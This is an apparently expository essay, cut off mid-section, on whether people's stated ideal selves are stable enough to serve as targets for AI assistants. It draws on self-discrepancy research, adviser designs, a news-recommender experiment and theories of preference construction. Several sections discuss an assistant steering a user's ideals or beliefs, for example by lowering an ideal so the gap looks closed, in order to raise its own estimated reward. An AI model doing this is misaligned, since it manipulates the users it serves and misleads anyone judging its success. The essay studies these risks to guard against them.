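# Whether people's stated ideal selves are stable enough to serve as AI value targets

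## What ideal and ought selves are, and how an AI could aim at them

In psychology, a person's ideal self is the set of attributes that the person, or someone important to them, hopes they will have. The ought self is the set that either of them believes the person has a duty to have. Both contrast with the actual self, the attributes the person believes they have now. Psychologists mostly study these selves to understand motivation and distress. Some writers on artificial intelligence propose that a personal AI assistant should aim at its user's ideal self, helping the user become the person they want to be even where that conflicts with what they want at the moment. The proposal assumes that people's ideals remain stable long enough for an assistant to aim at them, and that the assistant will not change those ideals while helping.

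One survey respondent's answers to three questions illustrate the difficulty. *The Sign Estimator* (2025), a paper on aligning language models with people whose choices differ, reproduces them. The respondent wrote that they would like to have more patience and self-control. They wrote that they ought to be more helpful, and admitted to putting off the dishes until their husband, who works twelve hours a day, does them. Asked what kind of person they actually are, they wrote, "I would put everyone's needs before mine every time."

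Suppose this respondent asks an assistant to plan the evening. A plan based on habit would leave the dishes for later, while one based on the respondent's sense of duty would put them first. The ideal is harder to act on because its wording is ambiguous. The respondent wrote of wanting to be "a less selfless person" but in the next sentence complained of a tendency to be selfish, so "selfless" may be a slip for "selfish". The assistant would plan an evening off if it took the word literally, but would schedule the dishes if it treated the word as a slip.

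### Higgins's scheme

Much of the vocabulary comes from self-discrepancy theory, which the psychologist E. Tory Higgins set out in *Self-Discrepancy* (1987). Earlier researchers had compared actual selves with ideals without always making clear whose ideals they meant. In questionnaires, some asked respondents what they hoped to be, while others asked what respondents thought other people hoped for them. Higgins distinguished two standpoints, the person's own and that of a significant other such as a parent, spouse or closest friend. Combining these with three domains of the self (actual, ideal and ought) gives six self-representations.

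| Standpoint | Actual | Ideal | Ought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own | What she believes she is like | What she hopes to be like | What she believes it is her duty to be like |
| Other (here, her mother) | What she believes her mother thinks she is like | What she believes her mother hopes she will be like | What she believes her mother thinks it is her duty to be like |

The four entries in the ideal and ought columns are self-guides, the standards by which people judge and direct themselves. Higgins did not expect everyone to have all four. Some people may have only ought guides and others only ideal ones, and people differ in which guide they most want to meet. His dated example of a conflict between guides is a woman who hopes for a professional career while others believe she ought to be a housewife and mother. The whole bottom row describes the daughter's beliefs. Researchers ask her, rather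 than her mother, what her mother hopes for.

Higgins also distinguished between a guide's availability and its accessibility. A guide is available if the person has it in memory. Its accessibility is how readily it comes into use, which depends on how recently and how often the person has used it and on whether it fits the situation. He and his colleagues tested this on undergraduates who had described their selves four to six weeks earlier. Half the students talked about the person they and their parents hoped they would be, and the other half about the person they and their parents believed they had a duty to be. Among students who fell well short of both their ideals and their oughts, talking about hopes raised a combined score for eight dejected feelings by 3.2 points and slightly lowered the score for agitation. Talking about duties raised agitation by 5.1 points and dejection by 0.9.

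So people who have both an ideal and an ought self can feel quite different depending on which one somebody has just brought up. The experimenters measured mood, so their results don't show that the students would also have described different ideals. Still, an assistant that opens a conversation by asking about hopes, or about obligations, is doing much the same thing as the experimenters.

Ideal and ought selves are kinds of "possible selves", a term Hazel Markus and Paula Nurius introduced in 1986 for the images people have of themselves in the future, whether hoped for, expected or feared. Bak (2014), in *Self-Standards and Self-Discrepancies*, treated ideal and ought selves as positive possible selves and added two negative ones: the undesired self, which a person hopes never to be, and the forbidden self, which a person believes they must not be. Earlier studies that Bak reviewed found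 only weak correlations between how close people felt to their ideal self and how close they felt to their undesired self. An AI system with information about what its user hopes to become may therefore have rather little about what the user dreads becoming.

Hopes alone may also be a poor guide to where someone is heading. In *Possible Selves and Delinquency*, Oyserman and Markus (1990) asked 238 adolescents with differing degrees of delinquency to describe their possible selves. The groups hoped for many of the same things but differed markedly in what they expected and feared.

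### Measuring an ideal, and the distance from it

The standard instrument is Higgins's Selves Questionnaire. Respondents read definitions of the actual, ideal and ought selves, then list up to ten attributes for each, first from their own standpoint and then from their father's, mother's and closest friend's. Higgins preferred free listing to a checklist because people are more likely to write down attributes that matter to them and come easily to mind. In a later version, respondents also rate each attribute from 1 (slightly) to 4 (extremely).

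The researcher then compares two lists. If the same attribute or a synonym appears on both, it counts as a match when the ratings are within one point of each other and a mismatch when they differ by two or more. Opposites also count as mismatches. The discrepancy score is the number of mismatches minus the number of matches. Suppose someone's ideal self is patient (4), organised (3), funny (3) and brave (4), and their actual self is impatient (2), organised (3), funny (1) and kind (3). Patience and humour are mismatches and organisation is a match, so the score is 2 − 1 = 1. Bravery doesn't affect the score because nothing on the actual-self list corresponds to it, even though this person very much wants to be brave.

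Other researchers give everyone the same list of adjectives to rate. Bak combined the approaches by having 404 Polish students write six attributes for each of the four standards, then rate how far they already had each attribute and how far they believed they could acquire it. The self-guide strength measure also times respondents as they type their ideal and ought attributes into a computer and rate them. Researchers take faster responses to mean that the guide is more accessible and therefore stronger. These methods do not always agree, which matters for the later question of what a stated ideal describes.

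AI researchers have already used a looser, essay-like form. In *Twin-2K-500*, Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) included three open-ended questions from the Selves Questionnaire in a survey of 2,058 Americans. They used the survey answers to build "digital twins", language models that imitate particular people. The fourth and last wave of the survey repeated the behavioural experiments and a pricing study to see how consistently people answer, but it did not repeat the questions about selves.

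Higgins devised the discrepancy score to test a prediction about emotion. He argued that people who fall short of an ideal miss out on something good and should feel disappointed or sad, while people who fall short of a duty expect something bad, such as punishment, and should feel afraid or restless. His early results mostly fitted this prediction. In a study he ran with Timothy Strauman, the distance between students' actual selves and their own ideals correlated at .38 with disappointment two months later (0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). After they statistically controlled for students' distance from their oughts and for the other emotion, the correlation was .30 with disappointment and −.08 with fear. Guilt was an exception, because students further from their own oughts reported less of it.

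The specific pattern has not held up well. *Self-Discrepancy Theory as a Transdiagnostic Framework* (Mason, Smith and colleagues, 2019), which Strauman co-authored, pooled 70 studies and found an average correlation of .25 between discrepancies and psychological problems. But distance from the ideal self was more strongly related than distance from the ought self to both depression and anxiety, whereas Higgins had expected anxiety to go with the ought self. Because the pooled correlations were between things measured at the same time, they also don't show whether the gap causes the distress or distress makes people see a wider gap. A user who feels far from his or her ideals is somewhat more likely to be unhappy, but an assistant can't reliably infer from the kind of unhappiness which guide lies behind it.

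### What "stable" can mean

Researchers may mean different things when they call an attribute stable. In the table, three invented people rate from 1 to 10 how much they would ideally like to have each of three traits, then do so again a year later.

| | Patience | Humour | Ambition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 9 → 5 | 7 → 7 | 5 → 9 |
| Omar | 8 → 4 | 6 → 6 | 4 → 8 |
| Lena | 7 → 3 | 5 → 5 | 3 → 7 |
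| Average | 8 → 4 | 6 → 6 | 4 → 8 |

Rank-order stability, the extent to which people keep their positions relative to one another on a trait, is perfect here. Ruth stays above Omar and Omar above Lena on every trait, so the correlation between the two occasions is 1. But all three have reversed their priorities, so profile stability, which compares one person's pattern of answers across traits at the two times, is −1 for each of them. Average patience has halved and average ambition has doubled, while the average over all three traits is still 6.

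A person's profile can also stay stable while their rank among other people changes. Suppose Ruth and Omar had kept the same ratings and Lena had raised each of hers by three points, to 10, 8 and 6. Her profile would be perfectly stable, since she still puts patience first and ambition last. But she would have moved from the lowest of the three to the highest on every trait, and the rank-order correlation would be −0.5.

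*Stick to your role!*, a study of the values that language models express, illustrates the difference between rank-order and profile stability. Rank-order stability concerns whether Jack always values tradition more than Jane does, and profile stability concerns whether Jack always values tradition more than benevolence. An assistant with one user needs to know about profile stability, but researchers more often study other kinds. *Key insights from studies on the stability of personality disorders*, a review from a neighbouring field, identifies average-level and rank-order stability as the two types that researchers study most. *Individual and generational value change in an adult population*, which follows people's values over twelve years, is more useful here because it reports profile stability separately from the other two.

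For ideals in particular, stability also depends on whether people list the same attributes each time. Lena might include "patient" among six ideal attributes in January and leave it out in June, yet rate patience 7 both times when asked about it directly. In Higgins's terms, the attribute has stayed available but become less accessible. The measured overlap between lists also depends on the scoring. If three of her six words recur and "calm" replaces "patient", the overlap is three out of six, or four if the researcher counts the two words as synonyms.

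The other is resistance to influence. Ruth's ideal might stay the same for ten years because nobody argued with it, and then change after one evening with a persuasive assistant. Retests made in ordinary life cannot rule this out. Higgins did have a reason to expect some resistance. He asked why people who suffer from falling short of their standards don't lower them, and suggested that children who come to believe they must meet their parents' standards to keep their parents' love will resist changing those standards later. That was a conjecture about where painful discrepancies come from, and it would not obviously cover an ideal that someone picked up last year.

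### The ideal as a value target

A value target is what developers build an AI system to serve or bring about on a person's behalf. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, distinguished several candidates: instructions, expressed intentions, revealed preferences (those a person's choices imply), ideal preferences (roughly, those the person would have if better informed), interests, and values. A stated ideal is probably closest to values, though it doesn't quite fit any of these categories.

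Imagine a man who hopes to become more patient but is furious with his brother. He instructs his assistant to draft a message calling the brother useless, because at that moment he wants to hurt him. He has sent six similar messages since the spring, which suggests that he likes sending them. His stated ideal conflicts with his instruction, his current desire and his past choices. Unlike them, it describes an attribute he would like to have over years rather than a particular act, and he can hold it sincerely while acting against it every week.

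Each of the alternatives has well-known faults. Gabriel used the story of King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for, to show the problem with following instructions literally. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) objects to relying on people's choices and clicks because the preferences behind them may be underspecified, misinformed, harmful or adaptive (shaped by what people have learned to put up with). *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that people construct their preferences from their values, norms and reasons, so an AI should treat preferences as evidence of what to serve and not as the target. The same worry applies to stated ideals, because people compose them when asked.

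*What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) proposes tests for the components of an alignment target. People must be able to understand them, and they must be clear enough to judge a model's behaviour by. If several people's values shape one model, there must be a way to reconcile those values. Stated ideals pass the first test easily. The respondent with the dishes shows how they can fail the second. A single user faces a small version of the third problem when their own hopes conflict with a parent's.

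Lang (2025), in *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?*, described one design for an assistant that aims at a user's ideal self. The system gathers information from questionnaires and interviews, the user's online behaviour, or both. It models the user's present and aspirational selves, then gives the advice most likely to narrow the gap between them. In Lang's example, a user asks whether to eat a meat dish that a generous host has offered. The comparison favours declining if the user hopes to become a vegetarian, but may favour eating if the user hopes above all to be a gracious guest.

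Lang wanted both models to be open to revision because people's aspirations change, but the AI itself may cause the change. In tracking, the user's ideal changes for reasons independent of the AI, such as a bereavement or a new job, and the model changes to match. In steering, the AI's actions change the ideal, whether or not anyone intended them to.

Suppose a user's actual patience is 4 and their ideal patience is 9, a gap of 5. Advice that helps the user reach 7 cuts the gap to 2. Conversation that leaves the user content with an ideal of 6 also cuts it to 2, and may take much less effort. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) formally studies this kind of situation, using a reward function (the score an AI system tries to maximise) that can change over time and that the system's actions can affect. The paper notes that such a function could encode any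 of Gabriel's targets, so choosing a loftier target does not by itself remove the possibility of influence. Comparing the system's picture of the ideal with what the user now says would not reveal that influence, because they match after both successful tracking and successful steering. Only the history of how the user came to state that ideal distinguishes the two cases.

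## The case for serving the person someone wants to be

Many recommendation systems already have a value target, roughly whatever their users click on. The case for serving ideals starts with the problems this target causes. A reader may want even-handed political reporting and still click on a sensational opinion piece when both are on offer. A system that learns from clicks will then offer more sensational pieces, and further clicks will seem to confirm that the reader wants them. Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023), in *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, describe such a reader as having an actual preference for the sensational piece and an ideal preference, the one she would like to have, for the even-handed reporting.

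If a system doesn't treat clicks as proof of what users want, somebody has to decide which of their inclinations it should serve. A company that decides its users should read less gossip imposes its own idea of a good life on them. Officials do something similar when they design "nudges", such as schemes that steer people towards saving for retirement, because they usually pick one outcome for everybody. A stated ideal, by contrast, comes from the user. If a man has told his assistant that he hopes to become more patient, and it suggests waiting until morning before he sends his brother another insult, it is applying a standard that he gave it.

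This is still somewhat paternalistic, since he wants to send the message now. But the alternatives are to help him insult his brother or to hold him to a standard he never chose. The argument works only for ideals he holds for himself. If he knows his mother hopes he will be patient but doesn't share that hope, the assistant is enforcing her standard.

### Two proposed advisers

Lang's two-model assistant would help users close the gap between their present and aspirational selves, and he imagines it as a product people choose to use. The aspirational model also includes how the user wants to reach that ideal. If someone hopes to lose twenty pounds by Christmas through diet and lifestyle changes, an adviser that recommended starvation because it is faster would have misread the ideal.

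Lang compares this design with generic advisers, each with a fixed doctrine such as utilitarianism or Calvinism, and finds three advantages in personalisation. One is that more people would have a reason to start using the adviser. People have little reason to pick a Calvinist adviser unless they already lean towards Calvinism, but a personalised adviser can start without a doctrine and take on the mixture of values that most people have, including friendship, honesty, faith and the customs of their community. Even a committed utilitarian probably disagrees with other utilitarians about something, and a personalised adviser can record that disagreement.

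Another advantage is that advice about hard decisions can be fitted to the person making them. Someone deciding whether to study law or botany gets little help from general remarks about justice or the examined life. An adviser that knows her could remind her why she once wanted to be a botanist and describe what each career would involve for her. It could also tell her when neither option is better than the other and she just has to choose.

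A personalised adviser also leaves room for growth. A generic utilitarian adviser will never soften its defence of utilitarianism, so a user who has begun to doubt it will hear only rebuttals. Lang's adviser can revise its models, so it must judge whether a user who disowns an old ideal has really changed or is making excuses. This is part of what Lang calls the Anchoring Problem.

One objection is that some people have terrible ideals. Lang considers a sincere eugenicist who favours forced sterilisation, and suggests that developers could either accept the risk, as they do with other technologies, or exclude values far outside ordinary moral debate. He prefers to reply that an adviser that questions its users closely will tend to weaken their bad values. Lang offers this as a conditional, and it depends on whether self-examination does weaken bad values. He is more convincing when he limits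 what the adviser claims. It would never tell users what is right, only what they might tell themselves if they were more like the people they wished to be.

*Know Thyself, Improve Thyself* (Giubilini, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) relies more than Lang does on the record of what a person has written and done. It proposes iSAGE, a language model that developers would fine-tune on material the user selects, such as reflections on ethical topics, social media posts, answers to ethical questionnaires and transcripts of conversations about dilemmas. It gives two reasons for looking beyond what people say about themselves: people often discover what they value by noticing what they have chosen, and their memories of those choices tend to flatter them.

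iSAGE would typically answer that someone who has made the user's past choices ranks two particular values above a third, and so would probably choose one option over another. It would also report its confidence and evidence, so that the user could reject the description.

The main example is Alex, who cares about family and loyalty, calls her parents every week and visits them every holiday. She then takes a job with long hours and frequent travel. iSAGE detects from her calendar and email that the gaps between visits are growing, and it suggests video calls before her next trips. It might also show her that career and success have become more important to her over the past year, relative to family and loyalty, and leave her to decide whether she wanted that change.

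Alex could respond by calling her parents or by deciding that her career now matters more. Giubilini and colleagues accept either response, since they write that awareness of such a gap can motivate a change in ideals or in actions, but only calling her parents serves the ideal Alex started with. Giubilini and colleagues also worry that a committed environmentalist who learns how far he has fallen short might give up the cause. So even accurate feedback that doesn't try to persuade could lower someone's ideals, whether or not the system has an incentive to lower them.

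Both designs are conceptual proposals. Giubilini and colleagues cite a study in which language models judged people's preferences from short profiles and were right more than 80% of the time when they reported high confidence, but acknowledge that nobody had tested these abilities in personal moral guidance. They also assume that a person's values stay relatively stable over the short and medium term and shift over longer periods, but they don't say how long these periods are.

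### A test with news articles

Khambatta and colleagues did build models to serve people's ideals, though a much narrower kind of ideal. They first showed 898 people 52 social media posts of news articles. The participants rated how likely they were to read each article now and to save it for later, and they rated on 100-point scales how much they would "actually" and "ideally" want to read it. The researchers used these answers to train models that could take a new person's ratings of 42 of the articles and predict how much that person would actually and ideally want to read each of the other ten.

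In the main experiment, 6,488 new participants rated the 42 posts and then received one recommendation from the remaining ten articles. Each participant was randomly assigned the article with the highest predicted actual preference, the one with the highest predicted ideal preference, or any one of the ten. Participants chose whether to read it, but the researchers then had everyone read it so that the later ratings would not come only from people who had chosen to.

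The main comparison used the 2,504 people for whom the two models would have picked different articles. The ideal-preference model was more likely to recommend personal finance tips, while the actual-preference model was more likely to recommend a story about a paternity scandal. The figures below are average ratings on a seven-point scale, except in the first and last rows.

| Outcome | Fitted to actual preferences | Fitted to ideal preferences |
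|---|---|---|
| Chose to read the article | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed reading it | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Found the recommendation helpful | 3.83 | 4.32 |
| Felt better off after reading | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt the time was well spent | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Thought the company had their interests at heart | 3.43 | 4.00 |
| Would use the service again | 3.30 | 3.48 |
| Would pay per month | $1.84 | $2.19 |

People enjoyed the ideal-based articles less but still felt better off for having read them. Ten of the researchers' eleven preregistered predictions came true. They wrongly expected that people who got actual-preference recommendations would be keener to read similar articles in future. Among participants who would not have chosen their article, those with an ideal-based recommendation were slightly keener, by 0.27 of a point. The researchers had not predicted this, and the statistical evidence that the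 two groups of readers differed was borderline.

The results support the claim that clicks can be a poor guide to what people think is good for them. The commercial argument is weaker, because a 0.18-point rise in willingness to return may not make up for losing almost a quarter of the clicks. Also, the 60% who passed over an ideal-based recommendation had to read the article anyway. Normally they would not have read it and would have missed any benefit.

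The experiment is also only indirect evidence about the ideal self. It concerned which article people wanted to read, and a person can want to read about pensions without hoping to become prudent. The word "ideally" can cover both hopes and duties, so some participants may have been reporting what they thought they ought to read. Models inferred the ideals in the main experiment; participants didn't state them. The models' top choice was among a person's own top three at least 55% of the time, compared with 30% by chance. Because participants rated everything in one survey, the results can't show whether they would have had the same ideals a month later.

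Personalising recommendations did little to match people's ideals better, which bears on the argument about paternalism. When the researchers checked their models on the original 898 people, the articles that the ideal-preference model picked for each person scored 68 out of 100 on that person's ideal ratings. Giving everyone the single article with the highest average would have scored 65. On actual preferences, the gain from personalising was about twice as large, from 52 to 59. Either readers' ideals were fairly similar or the models could not detect how they differed. In both cases, a publisher that recommended the same highly rated article to everyone might have matched people's ideals nearly as well, without knowing anything about them as individuals.

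### Stated ideals and informed selves

A stated ideal can rest on a mistake. A woman might hope to become a surgeon because she thinks surgeons spend most of their time talking to patients. If her AI assistant takes that ideal as stated, it will help her apply to medical school. If it considers what she would hope for if she understood the job better, it may suggest general practice.

Philosophers have long debated that second approach. Henry Sidgwick considered a version of it in 1874, and Peter Railton gave an influential one in 1986. *Full Information, Well Being, and Reasonable Desires* (Shemmer 2011) reconstructs the steps that lead to Railton's view. On the simplest theory, whatever a person desires is good for them, but someone may desire a drug without knowing its long-term effects. The natural fix is to define a person's good as what they would desire if they knew and understood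 all the relevant facts and reasoned well.

That repair has its own problem, because the informed person has different needs. In a post on the forum LessWrong, crazy88 and a co-author describe someone who wants to see a film and would benefit from looking up the times. Their fully informed self already knows the times, so doesn't want to look them up. In Shemmer's example, a labourer's informed self has learned mathematics and loves proving theorems, but that doesn't make a difficult theorem good for the labourer. Railton therefore asked what the informed self would want the actual person to want. Philosophers call accounts of this kind ideal-adviser theories.

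The ideal self that psychologists study differs from an ideal adviser, who knows everything relevant and makes no errors of reasoning but may be no more patient than the person is now. Researchers can ask people about their ideal selves and ask again a year later, but they can't interview an ideal adviser. An AI system that claimed to serve one would therefore be acting on its own prediction of what the adviser would say.

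*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposes that a future superintelligent AI act on what humanity would want if we "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had grown up further together, so far as the resulting wishes agreed. The phrase "the people we wished we were" makes the ideal self part of the AI's target. Yudkowsky distinguishes what is human (what people are) from what is "humane" (what people, being human, wish they were), and he wants the AI to take account of both.

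Yudkowsky illustrates this with Fred, who has decided to kill Steve and says he is doing it to protect others. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and hopes to become a being of pure energy who hates nobody. Yudkowsky imagines inspecting Fred's mind and finding that his real motive is hatred of Steve. He also supposes that Fred's wish to be free of hatred will grow stronger over the years, even after Fred stops believing in beings of pure energy, and that with less hatred Fred would be horrified by his plan. Yudkowsky concludes that killing Steve is not what Fred wants in the relevant sense.

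The example keeps the part of Fred's stated ideal about not hating, partly because that wish will last, and drops the part about the celestial being, which depends on a myth. An assistant without access to Fred's mind would have to guess which parts of his ideal to keep. It might also find that Fred had not decided what sort of person to become. Yudkowsky notes that this uncertainty could spread to hundreds or millions of other decisions that depend on it.

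Yudkowsky is wary of pushing such reasoning far. He warns that extrapolating someone's wish to be better may add a lot of "distance", his term for how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the person as they are today. He thinks that between friends, the matter is settled if Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees. He would let an AI go further, but it should heed warnings from a distant future self more readily than positive instructions.

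A later account, Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, describes extrapolation as giving a person more knowledge, more arguments to consider, and more self-knowledge, with some extra self-control. It acknowledges that adding self-control raises the question of which parts of a person should control the others. A stated ideal gives one answer, since Fred has said he would rather not be ruled by hatred. The article also calls the proposal far too difficult to attempt with the first advanced AI.

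### Can an informed self give advice?

*Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (Sobel, 1994) argues that the full-information approach is unworkable. The LessWrong post sets out four of Sobel's objections, and the most relevant to stability is that a person has too many informed selves. A woman's outlook at 25 differs from her outlook at 45, so her informed selves at those ages may give conflicting advice. Choosing one seems arbitrary, and combining them requires a way to weigh their views against each other.

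Sobel also questions how the adviser could learn enough. He holds that people can judge some lives only by living them, and that living one life can make a person unable to judge another fairly. The adviser might therefore have to live every possible life in turn, forgetting each before starting the next, and recover all the memories at the end. Sobel doubts that a remembered life would seem as it did when the adviser lived it, and suspects that the process might drive the adviser mad. His last objection is that an adviser who had known such a rich existence might see the actual person's life as most people would see life after severe brain damage, and conclude that the person would be better off dead.

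The LessWrong post responds with a model inspired by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. An AI would simulate many versions of a person, starting from different times and developing in different ways, and let them vote and trade like members of a parliament. This provides a way to combine the conflicting voices and removes the need for amnesia. The post concedes that the model does not answer the last objection, and somebody must still decide which versions to include. If a person's ideals had changed greatly between the ages of 25 and 45, that decision could determine the result.

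They also point out that an AI that uses extrapolation to estimate what someone values can be useful without always being right. Ideal-adviser theories face a stricter test because they try to define what is good for a person, so one impossible case can refute them.

Connie Rosati (1995) questions whether anyone should care what the adviser thinks. As Norlin (1995) explains in a review, Rosati imagines a woman who freely points out her friends' faults. Her adviser must empathise with them to grasp how they feel, but if she lacks empathy herself, the adviser's wishes may not move her, much as someone who hates chocolate has no reason to order chocolate pie just because an imaginary chocolate lover would want her to. Rosati also doubts that the adviser could exist. To appreciate both a sympathetic life and an obtuse one from the inside, it would need a personality so changeable that it had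 no settled basis for preferring either.

Norlin replies that these arguments apply only if the adviser must know everything. They might not apply to an account that asks what a person would want if she knew all she was capable of knowing. Shemmer reports that Rosati herself was unsure how much the first argument proves, because the adviser could still have authority if it addressed the concerns that led the person to seek a better-informed view.

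Rosati also objected that full-information theories identify people with their current motivations, and so deal poorly with the question of what kind of person to be. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, answers by counting personal ideals among those motivations. This is probably the best reply defenders of the ideal self have. The tactless woman may not care about her friends' discomfort, but if she hopes to become kinder, she has a reason of her own to listen to someone who does care. The reply doesn't help if she has no such hope.

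If things are good for people because they desire them, it is hard to see why anyone should correct those desires. David Enoch compared the practice with checking the battery in a watch. People do this because the correct time doesn't depend on the watch. If the watch's reading determined the correct time, a flat battery wouldn't matter. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, gives a convincing answer. Information helps a desire respond to what the option is really like, just as cleansing the palate between flavours helps ice-cream tasters learn which they prefer. Telling the would-be surgeon what surgeons do all day therefore doesn't replace her standard with someone else's.

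More ambitious corrections are harder to defend. Shemmer imagines an informed self who converts to a religion that the facts permit but don't require, and who then wants the actual person to convert too. Following that advice would be unreasonable from the person's current perspective. He suggests that, at a minimum, the person or someone they have good reason to trust should in principle be able to see why the advice makes sense. An assistant that corrects factual mistakes and explains itself can often meet that condition, but one that predicts a user's eventual conversion and starts preparing for it probably can't.

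### What ideals would have to be like

In the most defensible version of the position, therefore, the assistant starts from the ideal the user states and corrects only errors the user can recognise. This version avoids many of the problems with fully informed selves, but it depends more heavily on the stated ideal.

How long an ideal must last depends on what the AI is helping with. A news recommender can regularly ask readers about their ideals, so it matters little if those ideals change every few months. An assistant that helps someone spend four years retraining as a nurse needs that person's ideal to last about that long. The way a person ranks their ideals must also last, because an assistant often has to favor one over another when giving advice. Lang's dinner guest would need the opposite advice if she kept both ideals but reversed their order.

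Her answer must also depend more on her than on the occasion. If she would list patience after a quarrel and ambition after a promotion, an assistant that asked only once could spend months serving a passing mood. The argument about paternalism also requires that the ideal really be hers. It loses much of its force if she is repeating what her family or society expects, or if someone could have led her to a different answer without her noticing.

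Lang's argument and that of Giubilini and colleagues both allow for ideals that change, as long as the system itself doesn't cause the changes. If Alex decides in the spring that her career matters more than the weekly calls, iSAGE should accept her decision, provided she would have made it without a year of its messages about how rarely she calls her parents.

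## The case that an AI would change the ideal it is meant to follow

Research on decision-making suggests that people often have no settled preference and work one out when somebody asks. If ideals are similar, an assistant helps to form them whenever it asks about them or acts on the answers. Asking what Alex would have decided without iSAGE's messages assumes that she has an ideal an assistant can read without changing it.

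### Preferences that people work out when asked

In *The Construction of Preference*, a 1995 review article, Slovic argues that people partly create a preference by stating it. He opens with an old joke about three baseball umpires. The first calls pitches as he sees them, the second calls them as they are, and the third says they are nothing until he calls them. In his view, the evidence on preferences best fits the third umpire.

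Much of that evidence comes from asking the same people the same question in two ways. In a Las Vegas casino, Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein offered gamblers pairs of bets. One bet gave an 11-in-12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1-in-12 chance of losing 24. The other gave a 2-in-12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10-in-12 chance of losing 5. Both are worth 9 chips on average, and people chose them about equally often. But when asked for the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, 87% of those who had chosen the safer bet put a higher price on the long shot.

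Slovic's explanation is that each question draws attention to a different feature. People who name a price start from the prize, because it is also a sum of money, and then adjust downwards rather imprecisely. People who choose pay more attention to the odds. When researchers replaced the cash prizes with prizes such as cinema passes and restaurant dinners, the rate of reversals fell from 41% to 24%. Reversals also occur without gambles. In another experiment, people chose $1,600 in a year and a half over $2,500 in five years 74% of the time, yet 75% of the time they put a higher price on the later payment.

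The economists David Grether and Charles Plott tried to discredit the finding. They controlled for thirteen possible flaws, including the possibility that people behave oddly around psychologists, and still found preference reversals. Later researchers did eliminate the reversals in markets where people traded repeatedly, got feedback and paid heavily for inconsistency. Practice may have helped those traders discover what they had preferred all along, or they may equally have built a consistent preference because inconsistency was costing them money. People rarely get such feedback or penalties when their ideals are inconsistent, for example when they put patience first in January and ambition first in June.

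In *The Construction of Preference*, a 2006 collection with the same title as the article, Lichtenstein and Slovic suggest that people must sometimes construct preferences on the spot from whatever cues are available, even misleading ones. The casino experiment supports this for bets, but applies to ideal selves only by analogy. Most people have thought more about who they hope to be than about the selling price of a gamble, though they seldom have to put that hope into words.

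An assistant might ask a woman whether she would rather be more patient or more successful, and then how many hours a week she would give to each. She might choose patience but give more hours to success, because hours make her think of work. The assistant would serve a different ideal depending on which answer it used. If it went by the hours and filled her calendar with extra work, she might well come to think of herself as ambitious.

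### Constructive Alignment

In the workshop paper *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) build a theory of AI alignment on this research, beginning with three claims about preferences that they call axioms.

The first axiom is that preferences have layers. Short-term wants are at the bottom, followed by practical goals, commitments that belong to a person's identity, and finally abstract values. The ideal self fits best in the identity layer, where Kanwal and Tran place wishes about which of one's own motives should win. A man who wants to insult his brother tonight but hopes to become more patient has conflicting preferences in two different layers.

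The second axiom is that preferences change from one generation to the next, over a person's life, and with passing states such as hunger. They also change because of what people do, since people tend to like something more after choosing it.

The third axiom is that people construct preferences through interaction with other people, tools and whoever is asking the questions. Kanwal and Tran conclude that "elicitation is itself an intervention in preference formation". An assistant that interviews its user about her ideals therefore starts to influence those ideals before it gives any advice.

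Their evidence for the third axiom is weaker for ideals than for choices. Many of the experiments they cite concern how people choose, rate or price things, which belong to the lower layers. They describe identity commitments as stable across situations, and they note that choosing changes preferences mostly when those preferences were already weak or uncertain. Even many interviews may not change a hope that someone has held since childhood, but asking about a vague hope, like that of the survey respondent who wanted to be "less selfless", would shape it much more easily.

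Kanwal and Tran then treat alignment as a problem in control theory, the study of how to guide a system that keeps changing. At each step t, their model contains the state of the world (x), the person's layered preferences (θ), the person's beliefs (b), the AI's action (a) and the design of the interaction (m), such as how the AI frames a question. All of these affect what happens next:

(xₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁, bₜ₊₁) ~ P(· | xₜ, θₜ, bₜ, aₜ, mₜ)

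The next state of the world and the person's next preferences and beliefs all depend partly on the AI's actions (a) and how it presents them (m). Kanwal and Tran separate a from m to distinguish the influence of the AI's learned behaviour from the influence of its designers' choices.

In this model, the AI aims for the person's well-being over the whole period, which it can only estimate. It could raise that estimate by changing the person, so Kanwal and Tran add five conditions. The examples in the table are invented and are about the man with the brother.

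| Condition | What it requires | How an assistant could break it |
|---|---|---|
| Inner coherence | The layers of preference should not stay in serious conflict | It polishes his insults every week and reminds him every morning that he hopes to be patient |
| Reflective endorsement | Looking back at the end, he should not wish things had gone differently | He regrets a year of rows that it helped him start |
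| Bounded influence | His preferences should not move too far or too fast from a comparison course | It talks him out of wanting to be patient within a week |
| Epistemic integrity | Factual errors behind his preferences should not grow | It strengthens his false belief that his brother stole from him |
| Empowerment under uncertainty | When it is unsure what he wants, it should keep his options open | It guesses that he wants a permanent break and blocks his brother's number |

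Reflective endorsement has a gap because the man gives his verdict with the preferences he has at the end. If the assistant has turned him into someone who enjoys quarrels, he may look back on the year with pleasure. Bounded influence has to prevent this. It caps how far his expected preferences with the assistant can differ from those he would have under a baseline policy, both in total and at any one step.

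Kanwal and Tran deliberately leave the caps, the measure of distance and the baseline open. The baseline might be minimal intervention, or in education a human tutor. They also acknowledge that comparing people with how they would have developed on their own works badly when that development would itself be harmful, as in addiction. Their theory therefore identifies decisions about an assistant's influence that developers would still have to make.

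### A reward function the AI can change

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* uses a simpler model to work out what an AI would do under different targets. It starts from the Markov decision process, the standard model of an AI that acts in steps. This has a set of states, a set of actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and a single reward function that scores each step. The AI looks for the policy, or rule for choosing actions, with the highest expected total reward.

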